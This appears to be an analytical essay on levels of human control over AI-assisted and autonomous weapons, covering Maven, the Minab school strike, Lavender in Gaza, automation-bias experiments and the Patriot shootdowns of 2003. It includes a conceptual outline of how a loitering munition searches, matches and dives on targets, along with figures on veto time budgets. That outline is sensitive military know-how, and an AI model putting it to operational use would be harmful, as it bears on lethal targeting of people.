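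Critics argue that the list then determines the decision and people merely sign off on it. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar risk as these tools become routine. A former senior US defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, though Stanley's demonstration had made it easy to conclude that it was. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing how often reviewers reject a target and how long they take, and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

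The campaign's most serious known error was on its first day, when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to a satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

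In March, officials blamed people rather than software for the strike on the Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg report described in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

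An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to a Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

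It is unclear whether Maven put the school on the list, and the same mistake could have happened at level 1, with an officer reading the old database unaided. The stronger evidence against the list is that staff reportedly expected the software to have already checked the data. People who assume this have less reason to check for themselves, and adding reviewers won't help much if they all assume the same thing.

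Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help catch errors like the one at Minab, because software is good at comparing old and new images of thousands of sites. But the software can check only the data it receives, and an officer who sees no warning may again conclude that the target is safe to attack.

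## The machine proposes and a human approves

At level 3, the machine proposes a single target for a person to approve or reject, so the person cannot compare options as an officer with a list of targets can. How much control the person has depends on what they can find out before answering.

### What the operator sees, and what a yes covers

The approval screen might show a picture with the target outlined, a label such as "truck", a confidence score, a position on a map and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that remote operators of uncrewed systems depend on the interface for their sensory contact with the machine. If the screen leaves out a school behind the truck, the operator may have no other way to learn about it.

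Some proposals are much easier to check than others. An operator can compare the label "truck" with the picture, look up the position on a no-strike list and see how old the picture is. A claim that a particular man belongs to an armed group is far harder to check. Software might infer this from his phone records and contacts, which a photograph of him would not show. To test the claim, the operator would have to work through the underlying intelligence.

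Besides accepting the target's identity, the person who approves a strike accepts that the expected civilian harm is not excessive and that this will still be true when the weapon arrives. If someone approves a strike on a truck on an empty road and the truck then stops beside a bus, the approval is out of date. A careful procedure would therefore limit how long an approval lasts or require another check just before the strike.

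Approval may come at the end of a long process, since choosing targets can involve hundreds of people over several months, as Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*. For fixed targets such as bridges, Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that the most meaningful human control probably comes at final approval, when a senior official decides after consulting lawyers. The pilot who drops the bomb is too busy flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles to reconsider much. Sharkey's objection to level 3 is much more convincing when a single operator must handle a stream of proposals with little time for each.

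### Automation bias

Automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a farm truck that the software has labelled as military. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as children standing next to a real military truck, because the machine gave no alert.

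Sharkey attributes the bias to fast, automatic reasoning. An operator who has begun to believe the software's answer also tends to notice the details that fit it.

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example, saying that the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports only the narrower claim that the crew overlooked the altitude Aegis had correctly recorded.

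Laboratory evidence for automation bias goes back decades. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes an experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a second task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect instructions from the software, even though they could have checked evidence that contradicted the instructions. Another study, *Automation*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid, rather than general carelessness, caused errors of omission, but people who had it did modestly better on all the events where it worked properly.

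Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who gained by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Where experts did a task that resembled their real work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. A targeting officer is closer to these experts than to an online worker, but expertise helps little when the officer doesn't have time to apply it.

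### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's main experimental evidence against level 3 comes from a US Navy project to develop a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide quickly which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend one.

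The participants, 64 undergraduates at the University of Virginia, trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student received a printed table of missiles and targets, showing how much time remained to redirect each missile, and circled a choice while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. Each chose once with the plain table and once with added symbols that ranked three suitable missiles. For half the students, the recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account a piece of intelligence they had.

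Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations (p < .001), but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .222). They were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). The designers left recommendations out of the next prototype. They kept the software that found which missiles could reach the target, because nobody could search 128 missiles by hand in time.

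This is weaker evidence against level 3 than Sharkey suggests. He describes the students as using level 3 control, but they saw three ranked options, which is level 2 on his scale. (Cummings and Guerlain also call it level 2, but on a version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.) The students chose a missile for a target that someone else had already picked, so they never had to judge whether attacking it was lawful.

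The comparison also shows only that students did worse with bad advice than with good advice, not whether bad advice was worse than none. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. They cite a better comparison from aviation, in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given correct advice did better than pilots given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse.

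### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Two more recent experiments used tasks closer to identifying a target. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

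People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The survey dates from 2022, and many more people have used AI since then.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

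These percentages understate the problem because they appear to include trials in which the AI gave correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's reliability. They switched answers 8.5% of the time after reading that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% after reading that it was still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost the same.

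In about 45% of trials in both groups, the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. But judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it probably exaggerates participants' distrust of the AI.

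The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show how a trained crew would behave. They were students who typically finished the survey in 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The comparison with the public also cannot isolate the effect of military training. Cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The statistical model adjusted for this difference, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

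The order of events matters even more for level 3, because the operator sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent opinion. In both aircraft experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. The experiments therefore measured how readily people give up a judgement they have already made, and doing that is probably harder than accepting a suggestion before forming an opinion.

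### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human approval was a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program marked as many as 37,000 people and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. They also said officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone.

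One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the program made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. If that rate held across all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

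An officer who takes the names from Lavender's lists one at a time, and can only accept or reject each, is working at level 3, even though the use of lists suggests level 2. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man with no link to any armed group. It also would not show who else is in the building. Abraham reports that the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present.

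The Israeli military rejects this description. It says the program's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Its statement, quoted in The Conversation, said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. Both accounts could be accurate, since the statement describes a rule and Abraham's sources describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly compatible, and identifies the main question as whether analysts vetted the program's output before passing targets to the team that handles strikes.

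Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own practice, so it may not be typical. But a low confidence threshold would make careful review more necessary, because more weakly supported names would reach the reviewers.

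The Israeli army was under strong pressure to approve targets quickly. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and the prime minister asked why there had not been 5,000. He was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official said human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

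If Abraham's account is right, automation bias may not have been the main problem. Officers who adopt a list because their superiors allow it are following a policy, and teaching them to doubt software won't give them time to investigate. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's bias from orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The legal criticism also concerns the whole system. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

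### What more review time could achieve

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct nomination. A review that takes 20 seconds per target catches 30% of the errors, and one that takes 10 minutes per target catches 90%. The table uses these catch rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
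| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 70 | 10 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 7.2% | 1.1% |

The slower review prevents 60 more wrongful attacks, and each one prevented takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes of extra work. In total, the extra work would keep one person busy day and night for a week, or 21 people for an eight-hour shift. That is few people for an armed force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. Even with 21 more people, the US Army's Maven team would be a small fraction of the size of the 2003 staff whose performance it matched. A shortage of staff is therefore a poor excuse for a 20-second review of targets that can wait, though it is a better one when the target is about to fire or disappear.

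Extra time helps only if the operator has something to examine. If the screen shows only a picture and a score, the operator might catch about as many of the machine's errors in one minute as in ten.

Better software would not necessarily make the human check more useful. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the software improves until only 20 of its 1,000 nominations are wrong, but reviewers trust it so much that they catch only two of those errors. The attacks would be far more accurate than before, but human approval would contribute almost nothing to that accuracy.

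Approval is a real check if the reviewer would probably reject a wrong target, rather than approve almost anything. This cannot be judged from the rejection rate alone. In the example, the quick reviewers reject 3% of nominations and the careful ones 9%, but careful reviewers might also reject only 3% if the software is rarely wrong. A better test would be to mix nominations that are known to be wrong into an exercise and count how many of them the reviewers reject. Without such a test, a commander cannot know whether the approval step protects anyone, and an operator may take the blame for a decision they did not really make.

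### Can better procedures make approval real?

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results are somewhat encouraging, but Cummings reports conflicting evidence on whether training reduces automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance on it, since people with a little background switched most often. However, their survey compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. The most useful training would probably show operators how their particular system fails, so that they learn which mistakes to expect. Puscas adds that operators need additional training if the software keeps learning after deployment, because their understanding of it can become outdated.

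A badly designed screen can mislead even well-trained people. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias among airline pilots, and recommends qualification standards to ensure users understand their systems. The icing study advised designers to show pilots the state of the aircraft and not tell them what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. For a weapon, this would mean showing the operator the truck and its surroundings without a "target" label. The operator would then have to form a judgment before seeing the software's assessment, as participants did in the aircraft experiments.

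Explanations are a less certain fix. A screen could list the reasons for a nomination, but Puscas warns that such displays add complexity and can weaken human control. An explanation may also make a wrong answer more persuasive, particularly if it leaves out the evidence against that answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs that push people to verify the output independently. Armed forces may not check for this when they buy the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that, under the Pentagon's software acquisition process, a program can leave the planning phase without a fixed check that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

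Requiring operators to give reasons has some experimental support. Cummings describes a flight simulator study in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall. Requiring a written reason for each strike might have a similar effect if someone reads the reasons and questions weak ones. It would have much less effect if the operator could choose "confirmed military" from a menu or let the software write the reason.

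Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two people each catch 30% of the errors independently, 49 of the 100 wrong nominations get through instead of 70. Seven quick reviewers working independently would let through eight, fewer than one careful reviewer would, and would need 39 hours in total. But seven officers who all check only that the target is male will miss the same innocent men.

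Reviewers who rely on the same bad data can miss the same error. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. Technology and Society recounts that the review process did not catch the error. Cummings also warns that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if they work from separate sources and answer before seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided.

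## The machine attacks unless a human stops it

At level 4, the operator can only veto an attack, and the weapon fires unless they do. If the operator is distracted or undecided, or the radio link breaks, the weapon still fires, whereas at level 3 it would not.

To use a veto, an operator has to be watching, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and stop the weapon before the deadline. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage a supervised weapon can do depends partly on how long this takes. The delay may come partly from the communications link and partly from the operator, who needs time to understand that the machine has made a mistake.

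The default also determines who bears the risk when the operator is unsure whether an aircraft is hostile and does nothing. At level 3 the weapon does not fire, which leaves the ship exposed, whereas at level 4 it fires and endangers the people in the aircraft.

### An automatic engagement, step by step

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a well-documented example. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where operators watch the screens. An engagement goes roughly like this:

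1. Detect: the radar picks up an object and measures its position, speed and course.
2. Classify: software compares the flight path with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles. It also sends a radio challenge known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The result appears on the screen as a symbol.
3. Prioritise: if there are several threats, the computer ranks them by rules that people set beforehand.
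4. Countdown: an interceptor must leave in time to reach the threat. Until then, the operators can compare the symbol with what they know from elsewhere, such as the routes of friendly aircraft.
5. Fire: depending on the mode, the system either waits for an operator's authorisation or fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

The Phalanx gun on warships has a similar choice of modes. The table shows what each mode leaves to the crew.

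| Weapon and mode | What the machine does | What the crew does | Sharkey's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx, manual | Identifies a threat and recommends firing | Fires the gun or does not | 3 |
| Phalanx, automatic | Picks the target, fires and judges whether it has destroyed it | Can override the gun | 4, if there is time to override it before it fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies the target and supports the engagement | Must authorise the shot | 3 |
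| Patriot, automatic | Classifies the target and fires | Can halt the shot or abort the missile | 4 |

Level 3 and level 4 can be hard to tell apart. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) studies 28 air-defence systems and argues that when a system works at machine speed, a required approval can turn into a veto with a time limit. Official statements can also blur the difference. The paper quotes a British defence minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even for the Phalanx. For a gun in automatic mode, this is true only if switching on that mode counts as authorising whatever it then shoots at.

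According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He writes that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use this mode. The Army then used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the apparent success led it to trust the system too much.

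### The time budget

The time a human has to veto an attack is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, divided by the threat's speed, minus the time the system needs to classify and intercept it. The figures below are illustrative and assume that classification and interception take 25 seconds.

| Threat | First seen at | Speed | Arrives after | Left for a veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
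| Missile | 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Same missile, seen late | 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Faster missile | 20 km | 900 m/s | 22 seconds | None |
| Small drone | 5 km | 50 m/s | 100 seconds | 75 seconds |

In 42 seconds, the crew can check one or two facts, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on that course, but eight seconds is hardly enough to read the screen. Against the faster missile, the system cannot finish its own work in time, and pausing for a human would delay it further. The radar would have to detect that missile at 36 km to give the crew 15 seconds.

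An operator has even less time for each threat if several arrive together. With four of the slower missiles, the operator has about ten seconds for each, and with 20 small drones, less than four. When there is no time left for a veto, the last real human decision is to switch on automatic mode, which a commander does before knowing what will fly into range.

In practice, some crews have had very little time to decide. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Bode and Watts cite reports that the Tor-M1 can launch eight seconds after identifying a target, and that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. The operator tried to get permission from superiors but could not reach them because of either jamming or heavy radio traffic.

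The system probably did not fire on the airliner automatically. An Iranian commander said that the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile, but the two fly so differently that the software should not have confused them. Bode and Watts take this as a sign that the system was in manual mode. If so, a person made the mistake, and requiring a person to fire did not protect the passengers.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

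During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Sharkey, who misdates the shootdowns to 2004, gives them as an example of what hurried veto decisions lead to, but the official inquiries give a more complicated account.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew thought they were the target. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile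 killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

Several safeguards had failed before that minute began:

- The software's profile of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it drew on many types from around the world and not on the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted it.
- The aircraft did not answer the encrypted IFF challenge. The inquiry concluded that its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
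- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

(The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without direct links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.)

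The inquiry also criticised the Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. Bode and Watts report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

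The Tornado case fits Sharkey's argument less well than he implies. By the British account, the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval rather than a failed veto. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Doing nothing would probably have saved it, as one would expect at level 3. But the crew had been trained to see hesitation as dangerous, which removed the protection that a safe default is supposed to give.

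After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check each target before firing. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare them to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the missile, and the pilot died.

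US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

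The two versions imply different levels of human control. In Hawley's, the officer removed the last barrier to an automatic attack without realising it. Central Command said that people deliberately ordered the attack, after treating three readings of the same object as if they confirmed one another. It is unclear from the public accounts which version is right. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not abort the missile after launch, but Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

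There was nearly a third shootdown. On 25 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot, warned that a radar was targeting the aircraft, fired first and destroyed the battery's radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined the wider causes and found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot batteries faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms, so about half of its alarms would have been false even though it had classified almost every aircraft correctly.

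A narrower target profile would reduce false alarms but could miss a real missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from an unusual angle. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

### Why people monitor rare events badly

A year after the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked the Army Research Laboratory how to get crews to be vigilant at the right moment when the job is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

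Hawley argues that crews mostly can't be kept alert. Watching a screen on which nothing happens is hard mental work, and people cannot keep it up for long. Crews also learn from every quiet shift and every correct classification that checking is unnecessary. This resembles automation bias, but it sets in before the machine has suggested anything. In 2003, about 60 batteries faced a total of nine missiles in a month, so most crews probably had little experience of a real attack to compare with a false one.

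After an alarm, a supervisor has to work out which aircraft are friendly and where they are going while the time to object runs down. An operator who had been tracking the aircraft by hand would already know. Hawley writes that supervisors notice problems later than manual operators do and take longer to respond well. Over months, they also lose the skills they would need to take over, because the machine does the tasks that would keep them in practice.

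Bode and Watts add that the supervisor tends to have too little to do in quiet periods and too much during an attack. Since the software now makes most of the decisions, the supervisor may also not clearly understand how it reached them, and so have no good reason to overrule it.

Much of this rests on Hawley's experience and his reading of the research, not on a controlled test of Patriot crews. But he had described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, before the shootdowns, and an Army investigator who read it afterward told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

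Training can help, and the Army now teaches Patriot crews that the system is sometimes wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a weapon would nominally be at level 4 on Sharkey's scale but would operate at level 5.

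### Is a veto ever enough?

Sharkey objects to level 4 on legal grounds because it reverses a presumption. If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must legally assume that they are, but at level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to veto it.

Defenders of automatic air defence reply that the presumption of civilian status does not apply to missiles, and that a missile will hit if it isn't stopped. The 2003 record gives them some support. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. These missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. Claims about Patriot's success also deserve some caution, because the official success rates for the 1991 war were 79% against Scuds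 fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% against those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the overall rate below 9%. The 2003 result is more credible because other sensors observed eight of the engagements.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight, though Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a highly automated mode is necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

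Whether attack should be the default depends largely on what else the target might be. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 30 people, and an interceptor would certainly stop it. If the only other possibility is a jet with a crew of two, firing saves more lives on average when the chance of a missile is above about 6%. If the other possibility is an airliner with 290 people aboard, that chance must exceed about 91%. No crew knows these probabilities so exactly, but the gap is large enough to explain why the same mode can be sensible on a warship in the open ocean and reckless next to an airport.

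Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept this arrangement for narrowly defensive systems. Bode and Watts note that in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, because they target munitions rather than people, work within tight limits in fairly controlled places, and allow a human override. Bode and Watts disagree, arguing that through decades of using such weapons, armed forces have quietly come to regard a minimal human role as normal, and that this could weaken any future treaty.

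Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules that would accept a human veto as sufficient in some cases but not others, setting the required level of control according to the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it does its task. This seems more reasonable than Sharkey's blanket rejection, at least for a gun that fires only at fast objects heading for a ship. But the narrow target and the empty sea protect civilians much more than the sailor with the override does, so it would be a mistake to treat the override as a reason to use the same gun in a busier place.

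### Counter-drone systems

Cheap drones are now the strongest argument for automatic defence. The Conway Daily Sun reports that Iran has answered American and Israeli strikes with daily missile and drone attacks on Israel and countries around the Persian Gulf. But automatic defences can still fail against large numbers. Hamas overwhelmed Iron Dome with thousands of cheap rockets in October 2023, and Bode and Watts cite media reports that drones destroyed some Russian-made Pantsir systems in Libya.

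A single small drone is slow, so the supervisor has more time to check it than to check most missiles. But its owner is often harder to identify. A drone over an airbase at home may belong to a foreign spy or a careless hobbyist, and other aircraft may be nearby, so the crew also has more reasons to hesitate.

In a memo dated 5 November 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo concerns official permission to use the equipment, not automatic firing or an operator's veto over a single shot. But it changes incentives in a similar way, because officials must now account for delaying or refusing a request.

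A crew facing one drone over a base in peacetime could usually keep approving each shot and accept a few seconds' delay. Against fifty drones in wartime, the crew would have little choice but to let the system fire automatically. Most counter-drone units will probably have to be ready for both situations, and the F/A-18 shootdown shows what can happen when the person giving the orders loses track of which mode the weapons are in.

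## The machine attacks without a human

At level 5, people make their last decisions before the weapon starts searching, and it then attacks whatever fits its target profile. The operator who launched it may learn the result from a video feed or by seeing smoke in the distance, or may never learn it.

### Reporting and recall

Levels 7 to 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale cover this part of the range, and they differ mainly in what the computer tells the person afterwards. At level 7 the computer always reports, at level 8 it reports if someone asks, at level 9 it reports if it decides to, and at level 10, in the scale's 2000 wording, it ignores the human. In a weapon, radios and software settings determine which of these levels applies.

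A weapon at level 7 reports every attack. This is easy for a drone that fires a missile and flies on, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. It can send pictures until impact, and then another sensor is needed to determine what it hit. Level 8 suits a drone that keeps radio silence because the enemy could locate its transmitter. The drone stores its records until the crew requests them or it lands, and any mistake it is making can continue until then. At level 9, software selects what to send, which might make sense when dozens of drones share a narrow radio channel. In practice, the software follows a ranking of messages that a programmer set beforehand. If "target destroyed" ranks above "unidentified people nearby", the commander may receive only the first message.

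No known weapon reaches the original level 10, where it would decide whether its side should attack at all. But many weapons ignore the human in the plainer sense that they do not respond to an order to stop. There are several possible reasons:

- The weapon has no receiver. Leaving it out saves weight and money, and gives the enemy no link to jam.
- The weapon has a receiver, but jamming, distance or terrain blocks the order. What happens next depends on how someone set the weapon up. It might fly home, circle, crash in an empty field or carry on with the attack.
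- The designers ruled out a recall, for example by making the weapon reject new commands once it starts its dive. They may have feared that an enemy would learn to forge the order to abort.

A weapon may be able to send reports without being able to receive a recall order, or the reverse. The crew of a drone that streams video but accepts no commands can only watch a mistake happen. If the drone accepts an order to abort but sends nothing back, the crew has to guess when to give one. Sheridan and Verplank's top levels differ only in how the machine reports to humans, so they do not show whether anyone could have stopped the attack.

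### From sensor reading to dive

A loitering munition needs very little intelligence to attack by itself. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. Search: the munition flies a set pattern over an area while its sensor scans.
2. Measure: a radar-hunting munition measures the frequency and timing of each signal it receives. A camera-guided one gives each object it sees a confidence score for every class of target it knows.
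3. Compare: the software checks the result against the target profile, which may be a library of hostile radar signals, or a list such as "tank" and "artillery" with a minimum score for each.
4. Commit: if an object matches, the munition fixes on it. If several match, a rule written in advance picks one, such as the nearest.
5. Dive: the munition steers to keep the object in the centre of its view until the warhead explodes.

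The munition does not check why the object is there or who is standing next to it, unless someone has programmed it to.

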